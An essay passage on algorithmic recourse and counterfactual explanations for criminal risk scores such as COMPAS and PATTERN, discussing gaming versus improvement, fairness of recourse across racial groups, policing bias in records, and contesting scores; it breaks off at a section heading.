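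The method comes in two versions. One tailors the probability to the individual and needs the full set of causal equations. The other estimates it for a group of similar people and needs only the causal graph, plus the assumption that no hidden factor influences several variables. An agency would also want the improved person to get a better prediction, and König and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions

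P(favourable prediction) ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

where t is the probability of a good outcome that the model requires. If γ is 95% and t is 50%, the person gets the favourable prediction with a probability of at least 90%. If the best available programme offers only a 60% chance of a good outcome, the guarantee drops to 20%.

König and colleagues compared the approaches on four artificial or partly artificial datasets. In one, an employer predicts programming skill from facts such as degrees and from activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. With counterfactual explanations and ordinary causal recourse, the advice to every rejected applicant was to polish their GitHub profile, and almost nobody became more skilled. With the improvement-focused method, the advice was to get a degree or gain experience. This advice took more effort to follow, but it held up much better when they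 trained a new model on the same data. These experiments assumed correct causal knowledge, so they show the method at its best.

The moral case for improvement is strong but incomplete. König and colleagues argue that an institution that promises to honour gaming commits itself to misclassifying people. They add in a footnote that gaming may be justified when a model does something morally questionable. This may apply to defendants. If admitting to a school expulsion raises a defendant's score, a lawyer might reasonably advise silence, even though silence does nothing to reduce crime.

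Improvement is also harder than usual to define when the label is rearrest. A man who moves from a heavily policed neighbourhood to a lightly policed one may lower his real chance of arrest without changing his behaviour. An improvement-focused program trained on arrests would count the move as a success. The distinction between gaming and improvement therefore depends on how well the recorded outcome reflects behaviour.

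### When many people follow the same advice

If enough people game a model, the advice stops working. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when an institution retrains its model on data that include people who followed its recommendations. Advice is performatively valid if the best possible new model also accepts the people who followed the advice and would have been accepted by the old model, whatever share of the new data they make up.

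One of their examples is close to criminal justice. A patient in a closed psychiatric facility applies to spend a day outside. Staff predict the patient's risk of self-harm that day from a long-term risk score and a short examination of mood. If patients learn which answers get them out, the answers no longer help predict risk. The retrained model then relies on the long-term score, and patients whose score is high are again refused a day out. The same could happen with COMPAS interviews if defendants knew which answers lowered their scores.

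Advice can fail for this reason even when people really improve. König, Fokkema and colleagues construct a case in which half of all applicants for a job have a degree. Of those with degrees, 55% are qualified, so the model accepts them all. It rejects applicants who have neither a degree nor any activity on GitHub, none of whom is qualified. Suppose these people all get degrees. The degree makes some of them competent, but only 18% are now qualified, because on average they had less aptitude to begin with. If their new applications make up a fifth of the data, the share of qualified people among all degree holders falls to

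(0.4 × 55% + 0.2 × 18%) / 0.6 ≈ 43%

That is below one half, so the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, including people who had one all along. Something similar could happen with a prison course. Its first graduates may do well partly because they were unusually motivated, and the course will look less valuable once everyone takes it to lower their risk scores.

König, Fokkema and colleagues prove that, without hidden common causes, advice can fail in this way only if it recommends changing an effect of the outcome, or if the model or the recommendation depends on such an effect. They tested the theory on five artificial settings and one based on college grades. In the college setting, retraining cut the acceptance rate of people who had followed counterfactual explanations or ordinary causal recourse by nearly 80%. People who followed improvement-focused advice kept their acceptance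 rate in all six settings. The researchers partly built in this contrast by making effects easier to change than causes, so that the first two methods would recommend changing effects. The experiments therefore show that the problem can be severe, but not how common it is.

Relative scores create another problem. König and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a threshold that rations a limited good may move when many people improve. COMPAS ranks defendants against a norm group, so if everyone's risk fell and the agency then updated its norm group, about a tenth of that group would still score 10.

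### Why recourse can make predictions less accurate

*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) shows that offering recourse can increase a model's errors even when everybody who takes it truly improves. This happens because recourse methods look for the smallest sufficient change, which moves people from regions where the outcome is fairly predictable to the model's threshold, where it is least predictable.

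In the ProPublica data, about 61% of the people whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk were arrested again within two years. If a research model predicted rearrest for 100 people with the same success rate, it would be wrong about roughly 39 of them. If all 100 then followed advice that lowered their real chance of rearrest to 50%, just enough to flip the prediction, the model would predict no rearrest for any of them. About 50 would still be rearrested, so the number of errors would rise from 39 to 50. If all 100 instead changed their predictions without changing their real chance of rearrest, about 61 would be rearrested and the model would be wrong about all of them.

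Fokkema and colleagues prove this for the best possible classifier, assuming that larger changes take more effort, that people follow the advice exactly, and that both outcomes are equally likely at the threshold. The result also holds for slightly worse classifiers if their unfavourable predictions are right often enough. In an artificial example with two overlapping groups, the error rate rises from 10% to about 31% when people improve and to 50% when they game the classifier.

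They also ran experiments on credit, census and home-loan data, though not on COMPAS. Nobody in these experiments acted on any advice, so a second model supplied the outcomes, on the assumption that people who changed their features really improved. Errors usually increased, but not always. On the census data, with the method of Wachter and colleagues, the error rate of a logistic regression rose from 21% to 30%, while that of one tree-based model fell from 15% to 5%.

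Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial and should not be broadly adopted in its current form. That conclusion is too quick for criminal justice, where accuracy is not the only thing that matters. In the example with 100 people, errors go up by 11 but rearrests go down by 11, from 61 to 50, which most people would consider a good trade. But if the old prediction would have kept all 100 in jail, where they could not have been arrested on the street, the advice leads to the release of 50 people who are then rearrested, and that has to be weighed against the liberty of the other 50. The error count can't settle this because it gives both kinds of error equal weight.

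The result also depends on people stopping at the threshold. If the 100 people lowered their chance of rearrest to 20%, the model would make only 20 errors. Improvement-focused recourse with a high γ requires changes of this size, so the objection largely does not apply to it, but each person has to do more.

An agency might respond by making its threshold stricter. Fokkema and colleagues show that, if people only game the model, the agency's best response can restore exactly the original decisions, so their effort gains them nothing. If people really improve, the same people as before can still get the favourable decision, but some must first lower their risk. This benefits the agency and the public, but burdens people who would previously have passed without doing anything.

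### Causal graphs for the ProPublica dataset

Nobody can apply these methods properly to the ProPublica data, because it lacks the interview answers that cover most of the plausible causes of reoffending. An improvement-focused program limited to the remaining features would have almost nothing to recommend. The missing causes also violate the methods' assumption that no hidden factor influences several variables. Drug addiction, for example, may have led to both a man's prior offences and his next arrest.

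A prior conviction can itself make reoffending more likely, since employers may turn away people who have one. Expunging it might then reduce the actual risk by making work easier to find. But if prior convictions predict rearrest mainly because both result from an unrecorded addiction, expungement will lower the score and leave most of the risk unchanged. The dataset lacks the information needed to tell how much each explanation contributes.

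Researchers have nevertheless drawn causal graphs for COMPAS data, mostly to study racial fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) uses software that infers possible arrows from statistical patterns. It runs the software once with no outside knowledge and once with an imposed order that puts race, age and sex before juvenile offences, prior convictions and the severity of the charge. Running both versions is sensible because it shows how far the conclusions depend on the assumptions. The imposed order is also reasonable, since a conviction can't change anyone's age, but we can't tell from it whether changing any of the later features would prevent a crime.

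*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) starts from a similar search, which allows for hidden common causes. The software returns several graphs that fit the data equally well, and the researchers narrow them to one using background knowledge, such as the assumption that neither the charge nor the number of prior offences directly affects age, sex or race. The outcome in this graph is the COMPAS score, not rearrest, so even if every arrow were correct, the graph could show how a person might get a different score but not whether that person would behave differently.

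An earlier paper, *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019), used causal graphs to reinterpret the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. It acknowledges that it does not cover the difficulty of making reasonable assumptions about the graph, which it calls an obstacle to proper use of the framework. The obstacle is larger for recourse because someone giving advice needs to know about facts that nobody recorded, while a fairness researcher can learn something from how race relates to the other recorded facts.

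### Risk factors that can improve

Criminologists were studying which changes reduce reoffending long before computer scientists wrote about recourse. They divide predictors into static risk factors, such as past convictions and age at first arrest, which cannot improve, and dynamic risk factors, such as drug use and unemployment, which can. Age fits neither group neatly, because risk usually falls as people get older but no programme can speed up ageing.

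The most influential framework for using dynamic factors is the risk-need-responsivity model, which the psychologists Andrews, Bonta and Hoge set out in *Classification for Effective Rehabilitation* (1990). The risk principle is to give the most intensive help to the people most likely to reoffend. The need principle is to direct that help at criminogenic needs, the dynamic factors that contribute to crime. The responsivity principle is to deliver the help in a way that suits the person's abilities, motivation and learning style.

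The need principle is a causal claim that changing certain factors reduces reoffending. A dynamic, or changeable, factor can predict reoffending even if changing it would have no effect. Similarly, cautious drivers may favour minivans, but buying one does not make a driver cautious. To establish that unemployment is a criminogenic need, a researcher has to show that people who find work through a programme reoffend less than similar people who were not offered the chance. Risk assessment developers rarely test this, because they choose and weight items by how well they predict reoffending.

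COMPAS follows the model's division of labour and keeps its risk scales separate from its needs scales. Most of the problems on the needs scales could in principle improve, but only some of them enter the risk scores, so much of that improvement would have little or no effect on the scores. A man who finds a stable home after years of moving about may become less likely to reoffend while his risk score stays the same, like the man in the invented case who gave up his old friends.

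The two kinds of scale also conflict under the risk principle. A high risk score is meant to bring someone more help, so a person who lowers it may lose a place on a programme. In Massachusetts prisons, staff assess needs only for people scored as medium or high risk, so a lower score can leave a person's needs unassessed.

### PATTERN, a score that federal prisoners can lower

The United States government built a risk score that prisoners are meant to be able to improve, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN). It did so under the First Step Act of 2018, which required the federal prison system to classify prisoners as minimum, low, medium or high risk and to reassess them periodically, using signs of progress that can reasonably be expected to change in prison.

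PATTERN scores prisoners partly on facts they cannot change, such as criminal history and a record of violence or escape, and partly on their conduct in prison. Breaking prison rules adds points, while completing programmes, drug treatment or schooling removes them. The total determines a prisoner's risk category, which affects how they can use time credits earned by taking part in approved activities. Prisoners in the minimum and low categories can ordinarily use the credits to move earlier to home confinement, a halfway house or supervised release. Those in higher categories must meet extra requirements first.

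This is much closer to recourse than anything research models offer on the ProPublica data. A prisoner can find out which actions count, take them, and have staff recalculate the score. But youth and a long criminal record can add far more points than programmes can take away. A young man with many convictions may therefore take every action that lowers his score and remain in a high category, while an older first offender starts in a low one without having to do anything.

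If the score is skewed, the same effort also helps some people less than others. The Justice Department's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* found that PATTERN tended to overestimate general reoffending among Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners. To reach the same category, a Black prisoner may then have to complete more programmes than a white prisoner who is equally likely to reoffend.

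The points for programmes raise the problem of gaming again. The tool awards them because people who complete programmes tend to stay out of trouble, but that may be partly because motivated people sign up. Once early transfer depends on the score, less motivated people have a reason to sign up too. As in König, Fokkema and colleagues' degree example, completion could then become a weaker predictor, and a later version of the tool might award fewer points for it. To separate a course's effect from its participants' motivation, the prison system would need to compare similar prisoners who did and did not get a place, ideally with scarce places assigned by lot.

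### Whether to predict at all

In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018) argue that data analysis in criminal justice should aim to answer this kind of causal question instead of making predictions. They think the debate about bias and accuracy in risk scores neglects the more basic question of what the scores are for. Predicting who will reoffend does nothing to break a cycle in which contact with the justice system may lead to more crime. They propose using machine learning to find factors worth investigating, then causal methods to identify which social, structural and psychological conditions drive crime and what would reduce it.

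Their argument fits the evidence on recourse well. A model built only to predict will use any feature that improves its predictions, including ones that nobody can change or that have no effect on behaviour, and a recourse method applied afterwards has to work with those features. A study designed to test interventions would start with things that might help a person.

Defenders of risk scores can reply that agencies still have to decide who gets scarce help first, and the risk principle gives priority to those most likely to reoffend, which requires a prediction. This is a fair reason to keep some predictions for allocating help, but it does not justify using the same predictions to decide on detention, where the person gets no help in return for the score. Barabas and colleagues' alternative is also harder to carry out. Observational data can mislead about causes, just as they do about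 individual advice, so finding effective interventions requires experiments or unusually good records.

Kelly Hannah-Moffat, a Canadian criminologist, raises a different objection, which applies even if an agency concentrates on needs. In *Criminogenic Needs and the Transformative Risk Subject* (2005), she examines how correctional systems combine the language of risk and need. She argues that dynamic factors present offenders as people whom the right treatment can transform, and recast social disadvantages as personal deficits for them to correct. What counts as a need also depends on what the system is prepared to treat, and a prison can teach job skills more easily than it can address a lack of jobs in a town.

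Vocational and educational problems raise COMPAS's violent risk score, so a person who attended poor schools and lives where few employers are hiring may be scored as more dangerous partly for those reasons. The recourse advice would be to finish school and find work. Someone who fails to do so can look unwilling to change, even if the obstacle was a lack of transport or an employer's policy on criminal records.

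Supporters of the risk-need-responsivity model can answer that unemployment and addiction harm people, whatever their origin, and that helping with them is better than only punishing. They can add that a score made entirely of static factors would be worse, since people would still be penalised for the same disadvantages through their arrest records and would have no way to improve their scores. These are good reasons to record needs and offer help, but weaker reasons to let needs raise a risk score, because an agency can offer someone job training without treating that person's unemployment as a sign of danger. If an agency counts unemployment towards the score, it could at least record whether it offered the person any work or training, so that nobody reading the file mistakes a missing programme for a lack of effort.

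## Fairness of recourse between racial groups

Researchers call recourse fair between groups when people with an unfavourable prediction face equally hard changes, whichever group they belong to. The extra programmes that Black prisoners may need to complete under PATTERN are therefore unfair recourse.

Fairness of recourse concerns how far people with a high rating are from a low one, and whether that distance differs between racial groups. ProPublica and Northpointe argued about equal error rates and calibration (a given score goes with the same rate of rearrest in both groups), neither of which measures that distance.

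Suppose the invented scoring model rates ten people in each of two groups. In each group, it rates four people as high risk and six as low risk, and police later rearrest three of the four and one of the six. The error rates are therefore the same in both groups, and a high rating is equally predictive. But the high-risk people in group A score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, while those in group B score 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Each prior offence adds 0.2 to the score, and the threshold is zero. Having one fewer prior offence would bring everyone rated high risk in group A to or below the threshold, while everyone rated high risk in group B would need three fewer.

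Recourse can also be equally hard in both groups even when the model rates more people in one group as high risk. This would happen if it rated two people in group A and eight in group B as high risk, all with a score of 0.1, and everyone else as low risk. Most people would still want to know why it rated four times as many people in group B as high risk.

### Distance to the decision boundary

The earliest group measure comes from Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*. They define a person's recourse, r(x), as the distance to the nearest counterfactual. The unfairness of a model is then

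gap = | average r(x) among the refused in group 1 − average r(x) among the refused in group 2 |

For a linear model, r(x) is the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold, divided by a constant. In the example with matching error rates, the average excess is 0.15 in group A and 0.55 in group B.

Gupta and colleagues shrink the gap by penalizing it when they train the model. Moving the boundary changes who is refused, so they retrain repeatedly, each time using the refusals from the previous round. For models whose internals they cannot change, they give less weight in training to refused people who are far from the boundary, which tends to pull the boundary towards them. They reject the objection that this lowers the bar for disadvantaged people, because it holds only if the bar was set correctly to begin with.

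One of their four datasets was ProPublica's, but they compared men with women, not racial groups. They took a random sample of 1,000 people with 402 columns of data and treated every feature as equally hard to change. They deliberately put no limits on which changes were allowed, so a shorter criminal record counted as a way across the boundary. A linear model trained with the penalty cut the gap by 84% among the people it was trained on, but by only 16% among new people. A more flexible version cut it by 99% and 23%, respectively. Both probably did worse on new people because a model with about 800 people and 402 columns can easily fit quirks of its training sample. The reweighting method did better on new people, cutting the gap by 43% to 56% for three types of model.

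The measure averages only over people the model refuses, so it can show worse recourse for a group even when some members are better off and nobody is worse off. Suppose three people in a group score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, for an average of 0.3. If the agency treats the two borderline people as low risk, the average rises to 0.7 because only the third person is still refused.

Averages also don't show how recourse costs vary within a group. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of ten employees whom a model rejected for promotion, five of each of two races. It measures each employee's cost as the distance to the decision boundary. One employee of race 1 is at a distance of 6, while the other four of that race are at distances of 2 or less.

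| Measure | Race 0 | Race 1 | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 2 | 2.2 | Race 1 |
| Share with recourse at a cost of 2 or less | 60% | 80% | Race 0 |
| Share with recourse at any cost | 100% | 100% | Neither |

If changes with a cost above 2 would take too long to be realistic, the second row is the relevant one, and it leads to the opposite conclusion from the first.

### Causal definitions

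Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, object that distance ignores the side effects of actions. Their group measure replaces r(x) with the cost of the cheapest intervention in a structural causal model and then compares the averages as before. They also propose a measure for individuals:

individual gap = largest value, over all people and groups, of | cost for the person − cost for the same person in another group |

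Treating a change of group like any other intervention in the causal model gives the second cost. Recourse is individually fair if nobody's cost would change with their group.

Fair predictions do not guarantee fair recourse. For example, a bank approves everyone whose income is above a threshold, and the rule is always right. Income is centred on the threshold in both groups, but its spread is twice as wide in one of them. The bank approves half of each group, but among those it refuses, the average shortfall is about 0.8 units in the group with the narrower spread and 1.6 in the other. The rule even satisfies counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction stay the same if their group changes. A change of group doubles or halves a person's shortfall but never turns a refusal into an approval.

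An equal average cost of recourse across groups does not guarantee fairness to individuals either. For example, half of each group might have a hidden trait, and a model might give the favourable output to people with the trait in one group and to people without it in the other. The average cost would be the same in both groups, yet every person would have received the opposite output had they belonged to the other group.

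Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that recourse is individually fair if the model uses only features that group membership does not influence, and if the same actions are available to both groups and require the same effort. In their simulations with linear models, restricting the inputs in this way reduced accuracy from 86–90% to 65–68%. In the ProPublica data, race plausibly influences prior offences, juvenile offences and the current charge, at least through policing and prosecution. A model restricted to the remaining features could use only age and sex. Recourse would then be equally available to Black and white defendants, but the only change that could improve their predictions would be getting older.

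Their case study used American census data on income, not COMPAS. They compared eight groups defined by sex, age and nationality. The gap was largest between older American men and older non-American women under the distance measure, but between older American women and older non-American women under the causal measure. An auditor's choice of measure can therefore change which groups appear to have the largest gap. The causal result also depends on a graph that the researchers took from earlier work.

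An agency also can't assume that making its predictions fairer will make recourse fairer. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) tested standard fairness corrections on financial data. Resampling the training data near the decision boundary improved both predictive and recourse fairness, but reweighting the training loss widened the recourse gap.

### Group audits that used COMPAS

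*Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduces AReS, a program that summarises recourse for whole groups in a short list of rules. Each rule describes a group, a starting situation and a change that would flip the model's output for most people in that situation. An auditor can ask for separate rules for each race and compare them before an agency adopts the model.

The paper used the ProPublica data only to test whether the rules worked. Following them flipped a logistic regression's output for 99.5% of people and a random forest's for 72.4%. The paper used randomly generated comparisons between features to set how hard each one is to change, and it does not list any COMPAS features as fixed. It reports no comparison between racial groups on this data.

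The paper's racial comparison comes from a study with 21 participants that used a separate dataset on bail. Rawal and Lakkaraju wrote a deliberately biased model in which white defendants had to change one thing, such as finding a job, to get a favourable output, while everyone else had to change two. Of the participants who saw AReS's summary, 90% noticed the bias and 70% described it correctly. Ten others saw averages of individual recommendations, and only two noticed any bias. This is good evidence that a clear summary helps people spot a crude bias. However, the comparison favoured AReS, because it recovered the biased rules exactly, while the averages were misleading by Rawal and Lakkaraju's own account. In a follow-up with a logistic regression, 89% of participants detected the bias with either method.

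*GLOBE-CE* (2023) improves on AReS by letting people in a group make changes of different sizes. User studies and experiments on four public datasets support it as a faster way to find recourse bias, but this result is about the tool, not about defendants in Broward County.

Kavouras and colleagues compared Black and white defendants on the ProPublica data. Their program, FACTS, searches for subgroups, such as men over 45 with a felony charge, in which the same change helps one race more than the other. They audited a logistic regression and allowed changes to age group, juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge. They gave a move to another age group a difficulty of 10 and a move to any other range of prior offences a difficulty of 1, so they treated erasing ten prior offences as ten times easier than growing older.

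They published three subgroups, each ranked most unfair on one of their measures. The table shows the share of people for whom a change flips the prediction. The head counts are inferred from the published percentages, which fit about 195 white and 517 Black defendants with unfavourable predictions.

| Subgroup | Change | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25–45, misdemeanour charge, 10 to 15 prior offences, no juvenile misdemeanours | At most one prior offence | 100% (2 of 2) | 83% (5 of 6) |
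| Misdemeanour charge, one minor juvenile offence | No such juvenile offence | 43% (3 of 7) | 28% (5 of 18) |
| Men over 45, felony charge, no juvenile record | Misdemeanour charge | 7% (1 of 14) | 0% (0 of 31) |

All three gaps disadvantage Black defendants, but they are weak evidence of a racial difference even within this model. In the first and third rows, one person accounts for the whole gap. FACTS also ranked hundreds of subgroups, and the most extreme gaps among many small groups are often due to chance.

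The second row also shows how much a measure can overstate unfairness. Kavouras and colleagues scored its unfairness as infinite because the measure they used is based on the easiest change that works for at least 30% of each race. The change in this row works for only 28% of the Black defendants, so they count as having no recourse at all. Another of their measures puts the gap at 15 percentage points.

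The first two changes are useless as advice to defendants. They make more sense from what Kavouras and colleagues call the macro viewpoint, in which an outside body applies one change to a whole group and bears the burden of making it. For example, a legislature could automatically seal minor juvenile records. The audit is then a sensible test of whether such a law would lower the risk ratings of Black and white defendants to the same extent, though a convincing test would need far more than 25 people.

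### How policing enters the record

All of these audits treat the criminal record as an accurate measure of past offending. Suppose two 30-year-old men have each committed ten offences and now face felony charges. Police patrol one man's neighbourhood heavily and have caught him four times, but they have caught the other man only twice. In the invented model, the first man scores −1.1 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.3 and the second scores −0.1.

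According to the software's explanation, the first man would have been rated low risk with two fewer prior offences. This is correct about the model but misleading about the difference between the two men, because he committed no more crimes than the man with the low rating. The only thing he can do to lower his score is wait until he is over 45, so the extra patrols have in effect delayed a lower score by 16 years.

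The distance measure misses this comparison because it averages only over people who receive an unfavourable prediction, and the second man is not one of them. The individual causal measure can detect it. If race affects how heavily police patrol a man's street, then changing the first man's race in the causal model lowers his chance of arrest per offence from 40% to 20%. He would then have two recorded offences and need no recourse.

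Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest replacing a feature that group membership influences with the part of it that group membership does not explain. Here, dividing the first man's four arrests by a 40% chance of arrest gives ten offences, and dividing the second man's two arrests by a 20% chance also gives ten. A model using these figures would treat the men alike, but nobody has the trustworthy arrest rates it would need for every kind of person and offence.

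Checking the model's accuracy would not expose the problem. If police keep patrolling the first man's street more heavily, they are also more likely to catch his next offence. A model trained to predict rearrest may therefore be accurate when it assigns him a higher probability, even though he is no more likely to commit a crime.

In reality, the size of such differences depends heavily on the type of offence. They are large for drug possession. *A Tale of Two Countries* (American Civil Liberties Union, 2020) found that Black people were 3.6 times as likely as white people to be arrested for possessing marijuana, although the two groups used it at similar rates. Police also have discretion over whom they stop. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Racial Disparities in Police Stops across the United States* (Pierson, Simoiu and colleagues, 2020) covered nearly 100 million traffic stops. Black drivers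 made up a smaller share of those stopped after dark, when officers find it harder to see a driver's race, and officers searched Black drivers on weaker grounds than they did white drivers.

For violent crime, the evidence mostly points the other way. *Race and the Probability of Arrest* (D'Alessio and Stolzenberg, 2003) used police reports from 17 states in which the offender's race was known. The odds of arrest were higher for white offenders than for Black offenders, by about 22% for robbery and 13% for aggravated assault. Beck (2021), a statistician at the US Justice Department, compared arrests with victims' descriptions of offenders in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*. For serious violent crimes that victims had reported to the police, the racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly from that of the offenders victims described.

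These findings are compatible because police learn of most robberies from victims but find most drug possession by stopping and searching people. The studies of violence therefore do not show whether police treat people equally when nobody has called them. The invented case, in which one man's record is twice as long for the same conduct, is plausible if the record consists of drug offences but not if it consists of robberies. The usual ProPublica feature adds all prior offences into a single count, so a research model cannot distinguish drug offences from robberies.

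In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) claim that prior arrests, which often appear in counterfactuals on COMPAS, are shaped by racial profiling and are not actionable. They are right that prior arrests are not actionable, since a defendant cannot undo them even if every one was fair. The evidence that racial profiling shapes arrests is strong for drug offences but weak for violent ones, so that part of the claim is too broad for the ProPublica records as a whole. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the racial difference in Broward County's prior counts comes from policing.

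The distinction also matters for Popoola and Sheppard's own definition of a fair explanation. They require that

P(explanation | relevant features, group a) = P(explanation | relevant features, group b)

The condition requires that people who are alike in every respect relevant to the task receive the same kind of explanation, whatever their group. It doesn't compare the two men of 30 if prior offences count as relevant, because their records differ. If the relevant fact is instead the number of crimes each man committed, the condition does compare them, and the model fails. An auditor therefore has to take a view on policing before applying the definition.

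### Counterfactuals that change race

Most recourse methods prohibit changes of race, since no defendant can make one. But Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactuals that change race can expose bias to the people who build a model and to outside evaluators, as in their example of the woman whose output flipped when only her race changed. The impossibility of the change is useful here because nobody will mistake it for advice. Changing only race also isolates the effect of that one input.

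Philosophers and legal scholars have objected that "if she had been white" does not describe a clear alternative. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that such a statement has no definite meaning until someone specifies what race is and which other facts stay the same. For example, the woman might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood, attended the same school and met the same police officers. Keeping everything else fixed produces a white woman with a life that few white women have had, but if everything connected with race changes too, the comparison is with a different person and no longer isolates race.

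Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, make a related argument against causal graphs. They write mainly about sex but extend the argument to other social categories, including race. A graph with an arrow from race to neighbourhood treats the two as separate, so that a researcher could change race and observe the effect on neighbourhood. They argue that being Black in America partly consists in being placed in certain neighbourhoods and treated in certain ways. On this view, segregation and police attention are part of what race is rather than effects of it, so race is not a separate attribute that a researcher could change.

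Changing an entry from "African-American" to "Caucasian" and rerunning the program is a clear operation that needs no theory of race. But this test supports only claims about the program, not claims about what would have happened to the woman.

Sen and Wasow (2016) offer a broader reply in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*. They accept that race is a composite of many elements, including skin colour, names, neighbourhood and social status, but point out that researchers can vary some of these separately. In field experiments on hiring, for example, researchers send employers identical applications under different names. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann can answer that researchers still need an account of race to explain why treating applicants differently by name is racial discrimination. That seems right, but it concerns how to interpret the result, and the experiment still shows that employers treated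 the applications differently.

The same approach works for the example of the two men. An auditor can ask what the first man's record would be if police had patrolled his street as lightly as the other man's, instead of what it would be if he were white. A city can change its policing, and the question doesn't require anyone to imagine him with another race. The objections therefore count against the individual measure as von Kügelgen and colleagues state it, because it changes group membership itself, but the measure can still be used in a version that changes a specific practice.

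In practice, developers can easily avoid failing the race test by removing race from the inputs, because no counterfactual can then change it. The invented model has no term for race, so it passes, even though it rates the two men differently because of where police patrol. Northpointe does not list race as an input to COMPAS's risk scores either. Prior offences can still act as a proxy, a feature that carries information about race into the model without naming it. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' simulations, removing the group label from training did not consistently make recourse fairer, and in one linear case it raised the individual gap from 1.63 to 1.80.

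Tests that trace how race affects a score can go further. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* separates the direct effect of race on the COMPAS score from its indirect effect through other features. It assumes that race, sex and age should have no direct effect, and treats prior offences and the charge as measurements that may relate to actual reoffending. A score could meet that standard and still reflect every difference in policing through the prior count. The indirect effect would include both those differences and any real differences in offending, and its size alone would not show how much comes from each.

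### Whether equal cost is worth having

Equal recourse is an attractive aim when people can act on what they learn. Gupta and colleagues defend it on grounds of agency, arguing that people should be able to improve their circumstances and that a system should not offer real opportunities to one group and token ones to another. On the ProPublica data, defendants can lower their scores only by waiting, so equal recourse would give them little agency. Equalising the distance to the boundary would mean that Black and white defendants needed the same average reduction in their number of past crimes, which neither group can change.

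A model that offers nobody any recourse counts as fair under some measures, because the share of people with recourse is zero in both groups. Under other measures, a lack of recourse in one group can go undetected. Kavouras and colleagues define one measure as the average change required of people who have some recourse. Suppose a model rates ten people in each group high risk. In group A, all ten would be rated low risk after waiting five years. In group B, one person would be rated low risk after the same wait, and the other nine never would. The average wait is five years in both groups, so the model counts as fair under this measure.

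The most useful comparison on such data seems to be the share of refused people in each racial group who can never get a low rating, along with how long the rest must wait for one. It doesn't require inventing a number for how hard it is to erase a conviction. It could also reveal a real injustice, if a rule about long records permanently excluded many more Black defendants than white ones. But an agency that found such a gap would do better to reconsider how it counts prior offences than to balance the waiting times. Von Kügelgen and colleagues similarly suggest that society might change the conditions that produce the data instead of adjusting the classifier. In their income example, subsidies to the disadvantaged group narrow the gap in recourse without changing who gets approved. For criminal records, the equivalent would be to change how police enforce laws against minor offences, or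 how long such offences stay on file.

Equal cost matters more for tools that use factors a person can improve, such as employment, but the cost of improving them is harder to measure. For *The Mark of a Criminal Record*, Pager (2003) sent matched pairs of young men to apply for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee. Employers called back 34% of white applicants without a criminal record and 17% of those with one. For Black applicants, the figures were 14% and 5%. At those rates, a white man with a record could expect a callback after about six applications, and a Black man with a record after about 20. If both were advised to find work to lower their risk scores, a standard cost function would assign them the same cost.

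## Using a counterfactual to contest a score

Advice to find work does little for a man whom employers keep rejecting, and a defendant with a fixed prediction gets no advice at all. Either may still be able to argue that the score is wrong or that officials should not have used it. Such a challenge, called contestation, aims to overturn an existing decision, whereas recourse aims for a better one next time.

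Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that to challenge a decision, a person needs information showing a serious possibility of error, enough that someone ought to review the case, but not proof that the decision was wrong. They also point out that the counterfactuals useful for a challenge are mostly different from those useful for recourse, because the features a decision-maker should not use, such as race and sex, tend to be hard for anyone to change. Recourse software that holds those features fixed therefore discards some of the counterfactuals a defence lawyer would most want to see.

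### Grounds for a challenge

A fact that a defendant cannot change may still be recorded wrongly. The 30-year-old man in the invented model has three prior offences and a felony charge, which give him a score of 0.1. If one of those offences belongs to somebody else with the same name, his score should have been −0.1 and his rating low. He cannot act on the counterfactual "two prior offences instead of three", but it shows that the error changed his rating. If he had five prior offences on file, the same correction would lower his score only from 0.5 to 0.3, which is not enough for a low rating, and his lawyer would need a different argument.

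A fact may also be accurate but improper as a reason for punishment. Karp (2023) argues that the First Amendment, which protects speech and association, bars courts from considering a person's abstract beliefs at sentencing unless those beliefs are connected to the offence. In Karp's view, factors in general risk assessments lack that connection. Northpointe lists criminal associates among the main factors in its general recidivism score. If a defence lawyer could rerun the software and change only the answers about the defendant's friends, the lawyer could learn whether this objection was worth raising.

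Sometimes a score depends on a trivial detail. In the invented model, the man of 24 with two prior offences becomes low risk on his 25th birthday. If officials assess him a week before that birthday, he can fairly argue that he will be no less dangerous a week later. This is a good reason for a judge to give little weight to the difference between his high rating and a low one. It doesn't prove that the score is wrong, since any rule with age bands treats people just below and just above a cutoff differently.

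Some prisoners have no option but to contest their score. ProPublica has reported that a Louisiana law prevents thousands of prisoners from getting early release because of their scores on a tool called TIGER. These scores are based mainly on facts the prisoners cannot change and do not reflect their efforts to rehabilitate themselves.

### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

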